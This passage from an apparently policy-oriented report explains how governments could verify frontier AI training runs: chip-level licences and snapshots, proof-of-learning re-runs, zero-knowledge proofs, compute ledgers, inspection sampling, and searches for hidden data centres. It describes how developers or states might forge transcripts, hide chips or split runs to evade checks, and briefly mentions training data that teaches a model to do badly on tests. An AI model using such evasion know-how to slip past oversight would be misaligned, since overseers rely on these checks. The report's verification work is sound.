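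A safety case can also go out of date during a run, because the model keeps improving. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a later OpenAI proposal that would require companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a capability threshold. The threshold would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published. A certifier could avoid some of these problems by approving compute in instalments. The developer of the example run might get permission for the first 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and then have to submit test results before using more.

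### Approval that needs several signatures

Chips could enforce those instalments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design by Petrie that puts up to 10,000 small circuits on each chip, using less than 1% of the area of an H100. Each circuit checks digitally signed licences, tracks an allowance that runs down as the chip computes, and controls logic that the chip cannot work without. For the example run, a licence would allow each chip about 2.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, plus a margin for repeated work.

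The circuits could require signatures from several parties. Suppose they held the public keys of two rival states and an international agency. Requiring all three signatures would let any one party block a run. Requiring any two would prevent that, but it would let one state and the agency approve a run over the other state's objection. Neither rival is likely to accept that for its own chips, so an agreement between states would probably need unanimity. One state might then use its veto to hold back a competitor.

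A licence of this kind limits how much the chips compute but not what they compute. It is also not yet ready for use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no working prototypes of on-chip metering, and cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them.

### Fixing the record during the run

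Approval covers the developer's plan. To show later that it followed the plan, the developer has to commit to its records before it knows which parts anyone will check. It does this by publishing a hash of the data, code or settings, called a commitment. The hash reveals nothing useful about them, but it no longer matches if the developer changes anything.

A developer usually commits to a large dataset with the root of a Merkle tree. The developer hashes each batch of data, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. To show that one batch out of a million belonged to the dataset, the developer supplies that batch and about 20 hashes, which anyone who has the root can check. The rest of the data stays secret.

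A commitment proves only that the record has not changed. The developer could commit to harmless data and train on something else, so the verifier also needs evidence from the chips.

Shavit's design gets that evidence from the weights in each chip's memory. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip holds a shard, a slice of millions or billions of weights that changes with every training step. At random moments, the chip's firmware (the low-level software that controls it) briefly freezes the chip, copies the shard to storage and computes a hash of it. The firmware either keeps the hash in memory that nothing else can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The timing must be random because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in other weights just before a copy.

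In Shavit's worked example, each chip takes a snapshot once every ten days on average. The run would leave about 105,000 snapshots, and only about one chip in 600 would have none, so an inspector can learn a great deal from a sample of the chips. A snapshot also won't match the developer's records by accident, because a shard of a million weights could take 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> values even if every weight were rounded to a single bit.

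The verifier still has to trust the firmware, and attestation is meant to provide that trust. The chip uses an internal secret key to sign a statement of which firmware it is running. It must also reject firmware that its maker has not signed and refuse to return to an older version that kept no log. This may be enough for a company with a reputation to lose. A state is harder to verify, because somebody with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat such protections. Shavit proposes tamper-evident packaging and physical inspection, since most attacks on hardware damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide. These measures do not help if the chipmaker has built in a back door for the prover.

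Another difficulty is that the same chips run climate models and other scientific work, and the firmware has no straightforward way to tell whether a job is training. Outside measurements of power or network traffic might help solve this problem, but until it is solved, Shavit accepts that some chips will have to be exempt. The guarantee then applies only to the chips that the developer lets the verifier monitor.

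### Re-running parts of the run

After the run, the developer has to produce the training transcript. Shavit writes it as {M, D, W}, where M is the settings (including the random seed), D is the batches of data in the order the model saw them, and W is the series of saved checkpoints. Repeating all 64 days to test the transcript would take as much compute as the original run, so the verifier repeats only parts of the training.

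Jia and others devised this method, called proof-of-learning, in 2021 to let developers prove that a model was theirs. With the changes Shavit suggests for inspections, it works as follows.

1. Before training, the developer generates the initial weights from a short seed with a publicly known random-number generator. It commits to the seed, the settings and the ordered data.
2. During training, it saves a full checkpoint every *k* steps. The checkpoint includes the state of the optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into changes of weights.
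3. After training, it hands over hashes of the complete transcript.
4. Only then does the verifier pick segments at random. A segment is the stretch between two neighbouring checkpoints, W<sub>i</sub> and W<sub>i+k</sub>.
5. For each segment, the verifier's program loads W<sub>i</sub>, trains on the declared batches for *k* steps and obtains its own version of the next checkpoint, W′<sub>i+k</sub>.
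6. The segment passes if the two versions are close enough, that is, if ‖W<sub>i+k</sub> − W′<sub>i+k</sub>‖<sub>2</sub> < ε. The left side is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two sets of weights, and ε is the tolerance.
7. The verifier checks that the snapshots from the chips fit the transcript, then tests the final model.

Because the developer would rather not show anyone its data and weights, Shavit proposes doing steps 5 to 7 in a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer brings the real files, the cluster confirms that they match the earlier hashes, and only the verdict leaves the cluster. The hardest practical part of the scheme may be building a cluster that two rival states both trust and keeping it compatible with each new generation of training software.

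Step 4 has to come after step 3, because a developer who knew in advance which segments the verifier would choose could do those honestly and invent the rest. If the verifier chooses afterwards, any false segment might be tested. Suppose 2% of the segments are false and the verifier tests 100 at random. By the sampling formula given earlier, the chance of testing at least one false segment is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87%. Testing 149 segments would raise it to 95%. But if only one segment in a thousand is false, 100 tests have less than a 10% chance of finding one.

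In the example run, 2% is 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, or 300 billion tokens. Fine-tuning with half that much can greatly change a model's behaviour. Sampling is therefore much better at confirming a run's overall size than at finding a short stretch of forbidden training.

Shorter segments reduce the computation the verifier must repeat but require the developer to store more checkpoints. With 10,000 segments, testing 100 means repeating 1% of the example run, which would take a cluster of 512 H100s about three weeks at 40% utilisation. The developer would have to store 10,000 checkpoints of at least 800 gigabytes each, or 8 petabytes in total, and more with the optimiser's state. With 1,000 segments, the storage falls to a tenth, but testing 100 means repeating 10% of the run, which would take the same cluster most of a year.

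The verifier can learn more from step 7 than from an ordinary test of a finished model. Because the transcript includes the training data, a tester can look for examples that would teach the model to do badly on tests, and can compare the model with earlier checkpoints. Shavit would also let testers train the model a little further on a particular task to see what it could then do.

### Why the re-run never matches exactly

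Two honest runs of the same segment give slightly different weights. Computers round floating-point numbers after each operation, so the order of additions matters. In 32-bit arithmetic, (1 + 10<sup>8</sup>) − 10<sup>8</sup> gives 0, because rounding the first sum drops the 1, while 1 + (10<sup>8</sup> − 10<sup>8</sup>) gives 1. Chips split large sums among thousands of parallel units, and the order in which they add the partial sums can vary between runs. The differences grow over later training steps.

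This is why the check allows a tolerance ε. Honest developers fail if it is too tight, but if it is too loose, a dishonest developer can depart slightly from the declared training in every segment and stay within the limit each time. The 87% in the example doesn't apply to that strategy, because every segment the verifier draws would be altered and would still pass. According to Shavit, later papers produced forgeries that passed the original version of proof-of-learning.

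One alternative is to remove the noise with software settings that make every operation happen in a fixed order, so that the verifier could require an exact match. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) reports that these settings slowed training by between 1.6% and 8.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s.

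The overhead may be much higher for large models. Developers often split a single layer's calculations across several chips, a method called tensor parallelism. The existing settings that make this repeatable reduce the bandwidth between those chips by 64–89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose writing special software to avoid this loss.

### What a forger would have to produce

Proof-of-learning was a defence against thieves who had a copy of the final weights but not the history. A dishonest developer is in a much stronger position. It has the true transcript to work from, and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the run itself. Its false transcript would have to meet all of these conditions:

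- It starts from weights that the public generator really produces from a short seed. This stops the developer from passing off a half-trained model as a fresh start, or one long run as several short ones.
- It agrees with the commitments that the developer made before it knew how training would go or when the chips would take snapshots.
- Every segment that the verifier might choose leads from one checkpoint to the next, within the tolerance, on the declared data.
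- It reproduces the shards that the chips logged. The layers around each shard must have a plausible history of their own and must feed it the right inputs, while the model's errors fall as they would in real training.
- It survives checks that the verifier has kept secret. Shavit compares these with the inspection methods that the International Atomic Energy Agency does not disclose.

Together these conditions look very hard to satisfy, but nobody has proved that they are. Shavit defines what a proof would have to establish. An honest transcript must pass with probability above 1 − δ<sub>1</sub>, so the false-alarm rate is below δ<sub>1</sub>. Verification must take at most time J. A forger who works for less than time F must have at most a 1 − δ<sub>2</sub> probability of passing, so the detection rate is at least δ<sub>2</sub>. A good protocol has a small J and an enormous F. Shavit leaves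 finding one as an open problem.

Under this definition, a transcript is forged only if it differs substantially from the true one, measured by how many data points would have to be added or removed to make them match. This matters for rules about data, because a developer could delete a few hundred hazardous sequences from a record of trillions of tokens and the transcript might not count as forged.

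Reinforcement learning poses another problem because the model generates its own training data as it goes, and the developer cannot commit to that data beforehand. Shavit sees no obvious way to extend the early commitment to this case. OpenAI's safety cases apply to this stage of training, so the runs with the most developed approval procedure are among the hardest to check afterwards.

### A working test of partial re-running

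The best experimental evidence comes from a commercial setting. In *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a customer pays another company to post-train a model but suspects that the company might skip some of the work or plant a hidden behaviour. The customer publishes the starting model, the data and the full procedure. The company trains the model, keeps checkpoints at regular intervals and commits to them on a blockchain. A committee then re-runs randomly chosen intervals. The company gets paid only if all of them pass, and it loses a deposit if it is caught cheating.

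Su and colleagues have the verifier compare gradients, which the optimiser uses to adjust each weight, instead of the distance between two sets of weights. They argue that the optimiser can shrink a suspicious change before it reaches the weights, and that a single distance can obscure a large change to a few of them. To set the tolerance, they ran the declared training honestly on different kinds of chip and recorded the full distribution of the differences.

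They tried this on language, vision and image-generating models across ten GPUs. The method caught every instance of four common kinds of cheating, such as dropping part of the data or computing at lower precision than promised. They then simulated a cheat who knew the tolerance and tried to alter the model's answers to chosen questions while keeping every change within that tolerance. None of these attempts worked, but the same kind of attack got past each of the three older methods they tested, including proof-of-learning, in at least one setting.

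The false-alarm rate stayed below 0.5% when the training set-up matched that of the honest trial runs, and reached 1.1% at worst when it differed. Audits repeat the test, which raises the chance of at least one false alarm. If each segment had an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, an audit of 100 segments that failed the developer for a single mismatch would wrongly fail 39% of honest runs. A mismatch should therefore lead to a second re-run on other hardware before anyone accuses the developer.

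The whole system added 14.3% to the computation, not counting the trial runs that set the tolerance. Saving evidence every 2,000 steps instead of every step cut storage by a factor of nearly 2,000 without letting any attack through.

Su and colleagues show that partial re-running can work on real hardware, which earlier proposals had mostly assumed, but their setting differs from a government certifying a frontier run. Their customer writes the training procedure and wants it followed, whereas in certification the party under suspicion writes it. Their verifiers also see the data, and the threat of losing a deposit would not be enough to make a state comply. The method targets only cheating that shows up in the gradients and leaves out attacks on the state of the optimiser. The 0% success rate for attacks is therefore good evidence that the method would stop a contractor from cutting corners,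 but much weaker evidence that it would stop a rival government from cheating.

### Proving a step without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof would let the verifier confirm a training step without seeing the data or the weights, but existing systems are far too slow for large runs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that one system takes up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Another takes about 250 seconds to prove one step of lightweight fine-tuning on a model of the same size. A frontier run trains a model many times larger over millions of steps. These systems also use exact whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips did.

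Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose checking only samples of a run's real floating-point arithmetic. The developer commits to the model's design, the data and the initial weights. During training, the chips hash six sets of intermediate values in each layer at every step, and a device on the network hashes the messages that pass between servers, so that the developer can't invent a run. An auditor signs the end of this record before anyone reveals the random seed that selects what to check.

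When the auditor challenges a step, the developer reloads the stored weights, repeats the step on its own chips and feeds the intermediate values into a program. The program confirms that the values match the earlier hashes, checks randomly chosen multiplications and additions, and outputs a proof. The auditor sees the proof but learns neither the values nor the model's design. The developer could also prove claims throughout training, for instance that the total compute so far is below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

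All of this is still a design, with no prototype. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away. They put the extra cost at 2–10% of a $100 million run, mostly for making the arithmetic repeatable, and describe this as about five orders of magnitude below the earlier estimate by Baker and colleagues. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because the 2–10% covers what the developer does during training but not producing the proofs when the auditor requests them. The 2–10% figure also assumes that the developer does not use tensor parallelism.

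The blueprint covers only pre-training in one data centre, and only for dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Extending it to mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning or training across several sites would need further work. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's largest open models are mixtures of experts, and post-training accounts for more and more of what models can do, so even a successful prototype would cover a shrinking share of frontier AI development.

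### Cost, secrecy and readiness compared

| | Re-running samples | Trusted hardware | Zero-knowledge proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 14.3% extra computation in the tests by Su and colleagues, plus storage for checkpoints | Short pauses for snapshots; the main expense is designing and installing new chips | An estimated 2–10% during training, plus the cost of the proofs |
| Secrecy | Whoever repeats the work needs the data and weights, unless it happens in a trusted cluster | Mostly hashes leave the data centre | The verifier sees only hashes and proofs |
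| What the verifier must trust | The cluster and the tolerance | The chipmaker, the firmware and the seals on the chips | The cryptography and the network device |
| Readiness | Tested on post-training by a contractor; no proven defence against a developer forging its own transcript | Current chips have usable counters and some security features, but no governance-grade meter exists | No prototype |

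A domestic regulator that can punish lying could start with re-running, because the method needs no new chips and a company has much to lose if its staff report a forgery. For rival states, every method in the table has a serious weakness. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* likewise describes the hardware mechanisms that a treaty would need most, including cryptographic proof of training, as among the least mature.

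The overhead of verification may matter less than it seems for a company that a regulator can compel, and more in agreements between states. Shavit notes that a 1% overhead would be far easier to accept than 20%, and that in arms control very strict verification can make states less willing to comply. Low-overhead checks on every run, with compute-intensive re-running only when something looks wrong, would probably be easier to negotiate than a full audit of each run.

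### What a run certificate leaves out

The certificate covers only the weights in the final checkpoint. If anyone fine-tunes the model afterwards, its hash changes and the certificate no longer applies. A regulator can therefore detect that a deployed model is not the certified one, but cannot tell from the new hash whether the developer corrected the model's spelling or removed its safeguards. Either the developer needs a new certificate for every change, which would be a heavy burden for a product it updates weekly, or small changes go unchecked.

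Scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, a memory or other copies of itself to work with, can make the same weights far more capable without changing the hash. A verifier who tests the bare model in a sealed cluster will not see what it can do with an internet connection and a month of computing time. A certificate could list the scaffolding that the testers used, but the training record would not show whether the developer had since built something better.

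The developer may also use the model internally long before releasing it. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's September guidelines cover reinforcement-learning runs but exclude both internal and external deployment. Internal use brings risks that training doesn't. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's staff can give internally deployed models access to the wider internet and to the company's messages, code and infrastructure. OpenAI now requires a separate safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. A public scheme that certified only the training run would have no equivalent of these reviews.

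Finally, someone may steal the weights and run the model on consumer hardware, which Shavit's system deliberately does not monitor. A certifier can require good security for approval, but the transcript of a run does not show whether that security held. Revoking the certificate after a theft would restrict the developer but not whoever has the stolen copy.

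## Accounting for all the other chips

Suppose the developer of the example run gets its certificate and controls 100,000 H100s. The run used 16,384 of them for 64 days. At the same 40% utilisation, the other 83,616 could have done 1.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in that time, five times as much as the certified run. Unless someone accounts for those chips, the developer could have trained a far larger model without telling anyone.

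To account for all the other chips, inspectors need an inventory of them and a ledger of how their chip-hours were used. They also have to test both records by inspecting a sample of chips in person, and to search for data centres missing from both.

### The inventory

An inventory starts at the factory, because few factories can make these chips. In 2023, Shavit counted fewer than two dozen plants that could work at 14 nanometres or finer, which efficient training chips require. Other stages of production depend on even fewer firms. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory the chips need, one firm makes the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC has no rival of similar scale in advanced packaging. Governments could count chips as they leave the production line, for instance by filming the key machines.

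Other companies then cut up the wafers and package the chips. This part of the industry is less concentrated, so Shavit proposes recording every transfer and holding the last recorded owner responsible for anything that goes missing. Once a chip reaches its final buyer, a directory would link its serial number to that buyer, who would have to report resales and breakages. The loss of a large batch would trigger an investigation. No single verifier could run the directory, so Shavit would have a consortium of governments run it.

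The directory records who owns a chip but not where it is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech and a high-tech way to find out. Inspectors can visit data centres, count the chips and leave cameras to check that none are removed. This could begin immediately, but the owner has to let the inspectors in. Alternatively, a chip could prove its rough location by answering messages from servers around the world, since a quick reply means that it must be near the server. The chip signs its replies with a secret key, but anyone who extracts the key can make another device answer in its place.

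Koopmanschap and Barten expect the tracking of new chips to keep working even if the rules later cover much smaller runs, because each chip has its own record from the factory onwards. But they assess only technical feasibility, not how the United States and China would each check that the other was keeping honest records.

### The ledger

Compute accounting means matching all the chip-hours a party could have used against the uses it has declared. Here is a hypothetical ledger for the developer's 100,000 chips over 90 days.

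| Entry | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Capacity (100,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours) | 216.0 |
| The certified run | 25.2 |
| Serving customers | 120.0 |
| Experiments and post-training | 40.0 |
| Repairs, restarts and idle time | 20.0 |
| Unaccounted for | 10.8 |

The last row is 5% of capacity, which at 40% utilisation would be enough for a run of about 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The ledger can therefore rule out a hidden run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but not one that passes the EU threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. For an owner with a million chips, the same 5% would be enough for 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so a large owner has to account for a larger share of its capacity than a small one to give the same assurance.

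A developer could also hide work inside the declared entries. If serving customers really took only 90 million chip-hours, the other 30 million would be enough for a run of 4.3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for declared work that seems slower than it should be. A verifier who re-runs a sample of that work can time it as well as check the results, and outside measurements such as power draw may reveal whether chips declared idle were busy. Scher and Thiergart warn that most methods of classifying what chips are doing can't easily show that the remaining unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation.

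The ledger also gives a rough check on a declared compute total. At full speed, the certified run's 25.2 million chip-hours would amount to 9.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so the declared 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> implies 40% utilisation, within the usual range of 20% to 60%. If the developer had declared 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> to stay below the EU threshold, the implied utilisation would be 10%, low enough that an inspector would ask why. But a declaration of 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, half the true figure, would imply 20% and might well pass. To catch an understatement of that size, the inspector would have to time the work.

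### What cloud companies can check

Many developers rent their chips, and the companies that rent them out already keep some of the records needed for this accounting, because they use them to bill customers. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that regulators should use these companies as intermediaries, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. A cloud company can check who its customers are and how much compute they used, and it can probably tell large-scale training from inference.

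The cloud company could calculate from its records, without seeing any code, that the example run used at most 9.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, however efficiently the customer worked. That would confirm that the run stayed under the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in the state laws. This assumes a 16-bit number format, as an 8-bit format would raise the maximum above the threshold. The company could also be fairly sure that the run passed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, because staying below that would have meant a utilisation of 11% or less.

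The cloud company cannot tell what kind of data the customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a required safety test, unless it has access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", in which the hardware keeps a customer's work secret even from the machine's owner, will eventually let customers prove such details without exposing anything else. For now, a cloud company can help enforce a limit on the number of operations but not a ban on hazardous training data.

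Each company also sees only its own part of a divided run. A customer could do 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training with three cloud companies, using 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> from each, and none of the three would see a run above the state threshold. Detecting the full run requires combining their records, which works only if the companies have verified the customer's identity. The US executive order of 2023, since revoked, sought to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the records to domestic frontier customers. They also warn that developers will move to countries with weaker oversight unless many governments adopt the same rules.

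Some leading developers run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with the companies that do. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to them, so that a company couldn't avoid those duties by classing its training as internal use. But a company's reports on its own laboratory are weaker evidence than reports from an independent cloud company, which has less reason to lie for a customer. Even independent reports would do little to reassure a foreign government that suspects the state of directing both the cloud company and its customer.

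### How many chips to inspect

Physical inspections test whether the inventory and the ledger are accurate. An inspector picks a chip at random from the directory and checks its serial number to confirm that the owner still has it. The inspector then reads the chip's log and looks for signs of tampering. Shavit suggests that an owner who does not want inspectors in its data centre could remove sensitive parts such as storage and send the servers to a neutral site instead.

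The log matters because it records the chip's weight snapshots. If the inspector draws a chip with a snapshot from a forbidden run, the verifier can demand that run's transcript. Shavit's formula for the number of chips to inspect is

s ≥ [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − (H ÷ aTC) × (1 − e<sup>−fT<sub>m</sub></sup>))] × (T<sub>m</sub> ÷ T),

where

- s is the number of chips to inspect in each inspection period
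- p is the probability of catching the run that the verifier wants to achieve
- H is the threshold, in FLOP
- a is the number of operations one chip can do in a day at full speed
- T is the length of the run, in days
- C is the number of chips the prover has
- f is the average number of snapshots a chip saves per day
- T<sub>m</sub> is the length of an inspection period, in days
- e is the constant 2.718…, the base of natural logarithms.

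H ÷ aT is the smallest number of chips that could finish the run in time, and dividing it by C gives their share of the stock. The expression 1 − e<sup>−fT<sub>m</sub></sup> is the chance that a chip saves at least one snapshot during an inspection period.

The formula assumes that the run reaches at least twice the threshold H. A snapshot from before the run passed H doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped at the limit. Shavit therefore looks only for snapshots from after that point and assumes that this later stage uses at least another H of compute. Strictly, T is the length of this stage. To have the same chance of catching a run that only just reaches the threshold, a verifier can put half the threshold into the formula.

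For example, an owner might have one million H100-class chips, each saving 0.1 snapshots a day on average, and a verifier who inspects every 30 days might want a 90% chance of catching a 90-day run at a threshold of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Shavit rounds an H100's speed to 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, or 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> a day. At that speed the run needs at least 64,300 chips, which is 6.4% of the stock, and 95% of them will save a snapshot in any 30 days. Each randomly chosen chip therefore has a 6.1% chance of holding evidence, and the verifier must inspect 37 to reach 90%. The run spans three inspection periods, so this is about 12 chips per period, or 150 a year.

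A sample this small is enough because a run of this size must use tens of thousands of chips. The table shows how many chips to inspect per year for other thresholds and stocks, with everything else unchanged.

| Threshold (FLOP) | 100,000 chips | 1 million chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 10 | 150 | 1,520 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 72 | 760 | 7,640 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 760 | 7,640 | 76,400 |

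As a rule of thumb, for runs that use a small part of the stock, the number of inspections is 2.4 times the number of threshold-sized runs the whole stock could do in a year at full speed. A million H100s could do 63 runs of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, which gives about 150 inspections. Ten times as many chips, or a threshold ten times lower, means ten times as many inspections.

Assuming full speed is cautious, because at 40% utilisation the run would need 2.5 times as many chips, and 5 inspections per period would be enough. The required number rises to about 25 if the chips train in an 8-bit format at twice the speed, or if the verifier halves H to catch runs that only just reach the threshold.

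Shavit published his own table in 2023, which is now mostly of historical interest. For 30-day runs and a stock of 100,000 H100s, it gave 24,300 samples a year to catch a run the size of GPT-3 (3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP) and 60 to catch a projected run of 1.27 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The figure of 60 matches an approximation that works well when a run uses a small fraction of the stock, but this run would need about half of it. The formula itself gives about 45, so the error only makes the verifier inspect more chips than necessary.

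Using fewer chips for longer barely helps a prover escape detection, because each draw is less likely to hit the run but the inspectors have more periods in which to find it. Shavit calculates that even stretching a run to 100 times its original length reduces the chance of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time doesn't help either, since the same total number of snapshots is spread over more chips.

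The staffing looks manageable too. Shavit guesses that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year. He estimates that about 232 inspectors could watch for runs of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. But nobody has tried inspecting AI chips on this scale, and he recommends that companies and governments start with practice inspections.

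The 90% in these examples is the chance of drawing a chip that holds evidence. If the prover can get a forged transcript accepted half the time, the detection rate is closer to 45%. The formula also assumes that every chip in the stock is in the directory and keeps a log.

### Chips outside the sample

Exempting even a small share of chips can defeat the calculation. Shavit would like to exempt some chips used for teaching and small-scale research, where compliance would cost too much, and accepts that others will have to be exempt until firmware can recognise training. But the run in the example fits on 6.4% of a million chips. An owner allowed to exempt 7% could do the whole run on exempt chips, and inspectors would find nothing however many of the others they examined. For a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP over 90 days, 0.13% would be enough. A regulator therefore has to set the exemption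 according to the threshold, and make it a number of chips rather than a percentage. Shavit suggests limiting how exempt chips connect to each other, so that they can't train a large model together, but leaves open how to confirm the wiring afterwards.

Owners can also split a forbidden run among themselves. Suppose ten companies have a million chips each and contribute equally to the run in the example. An inspector who audits one of them, at 12 chips per period, has about a 20% chance of finding evidence. Auditing all ten at the same rate brings the chance back to about 90%. Shavit argues that an international verifier should treat all the owners as one large prover, particularly if a government might order companies to take part. This requires more inspections, but it is much better than auditing whichever company looks suspicious.

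Chips sold before tracking began are the hardest to deal with. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, a research group, which put the number of frontier AI chips worldwide at 20.2 million and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these but would still leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

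If those chips were as fast as H100s and somebody gathered them in one place, they could do 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about two weeks at 40% utilisation. They are more likely scattered among many owners, most of whom have nothing to hide. But a verifier can't assume that, and random samples from the directory will miss any unlisted chips. Owners could declare their existing chips when an agreement begins, but a state planning to cheat would leave some out.

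### Searching for hidden data centres

The remaining way to find undeclared chips is to look for the buildings that house them. How well this works depends mainly on the size of the building. The table lists the physical signs Koopmanschap and Barten describe and how long each site would take to complete a run at 40% utilisation.

| H100-class chips | Signs visible from outside | Time to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Time to 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
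|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts of heat; large cooling plant on a small building | 29 days | 4 years |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 293 days | 40 years |
| 100 | None; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | 8 years | 400 years |

Satellites are the natural first tool because they can photograph a site without the state's permission. A site with 10,000 chips takes up only about 2,000 square metres but needs a row of cooling towers or large chillers. This makes it stand out, since only 3% of US commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. However, the evidence that satellites can find such sites is thin. It comes from one image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

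Electricity records can narrow the search if utilities cooperate, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night and most commercial buildings don't. But smelters and paper mills also draw steady power, as do cryptocurrency mines, of which Koopmanschap and Barten report 137 in the United States alone. The records could produce a list of places to visit, but wouldn't show which of them are AI data centres.

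All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult. A site with 100,000 chips would reach 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in under five months. They say that they have not studied concealment closely and that intelligence agencies may be able to do more than public research suggests.

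A cheat could avoid needing one large site by dividing the run among smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart note that improvements in distributed training may allow groups of about 5,000 chips to work together on one large run. At 40% utilisation, the 90-day run in the example would need about 160,000 chips, or 32 such sites, each drawing about half the power at which the image classifier became reliable. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres. Sampling chips from the directory works equally well whether they are at one site or 32.

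*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers whether a state could hide a cluster of 100,000 H100s on the seabed in 75 to 100 sealed pods. Power and cooling would be manageable. The main obstacle is maintenance, because large runs break down every few hours even on land, and technicians have to reseat connectors and clean optical fibres by hand. A state could instead install many spare parts and connections, but that would take a lot of money and time.

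The cluster would be hard to find once it was running. Coastal currents would usually disperse its heat before it caused a noticeable change at the surface, and satellite cameras and radar cannot detect a pod 35 metres down. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of its transformers from 5 to 20 kilometres away, but they would usually have to be in the other state's territorial waters, and wind farms and ships make a similar sound.

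Construction is much easier to spot. Teague and colleagues estimate that only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables required, and most ships broadcast their positions. They conclude that a state would do better to put its chips underground or in an ordinary-looking industrial building, where deliveries attract little attention and technicians can get in. Inspectors should probably focus on those places. Watching construction also can't reveal a site that was finished before anyone began to watch.

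These searches matter even if inspections of declared chips are excellent, because cheats will use whichever chips carry the lowest risk of detection. If inspectors would catch 90% of forbidden runs on declared chips but only 30% on hidden ones, the whole scheme would catch about 30%. Finding the owners of more old chips would raise that figure.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if the tracking of new chips works, a cheat can't add to its hidden stock, so the search for hidden data centres is mainly a task for the start of an agreement. The hidden chips will also wear out and fall behind newer ones. But more efficient training methods reduce the number of chips needed for a dangerous model, so a hidden stock may stay useful for longer than its age suggests.

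### Whose chips have to add up

A developer may use chips that it doesn't own. Suppose it owns 20,000, rents 60,000 from two cloud companies and uses another 20,000 that a partner supplies in return for shares. Even if every owner kept a perfect ledger, an inspector who checked only one ledger would not know what the developer had done with the other chips. The ledgers therefore have to record who used each chip-hour as well as who owned the chip. The developer must declare every chip it owns, rents or uses through a partner, and the verifier must check that declaration against the owners' records.

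Certifying a single run can't be separated from checking the developer, because an inspector needs the developer's rental contracts, list of subsidiaries and inventory to rule out forbidden work on the other chips. Without these records, an issuer can certify only that a particular run stayed under the limit, not that the developer did.

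## Telling permitted from prohibited work by outside measurement

The ledger above lists 120 million chip-hours for serving customers. The developer may refuse to show the code that would prove none of that time went into training. The verifier can still measure, from outside, the current the chips draw, the heat they give off and the data they exchange. Workload classification means judging from such measurements whether chips are training a model, running one or doing something else.

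### What training looks like from outside

Inference needs only forward passes, while training also needs backward passes and weight updates. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, argue that no disguise can remove this extra computation. For the same number of tokens, training uses about three times as much energy as inference. An operator can spread that energy use over a longer period, but this slows training.

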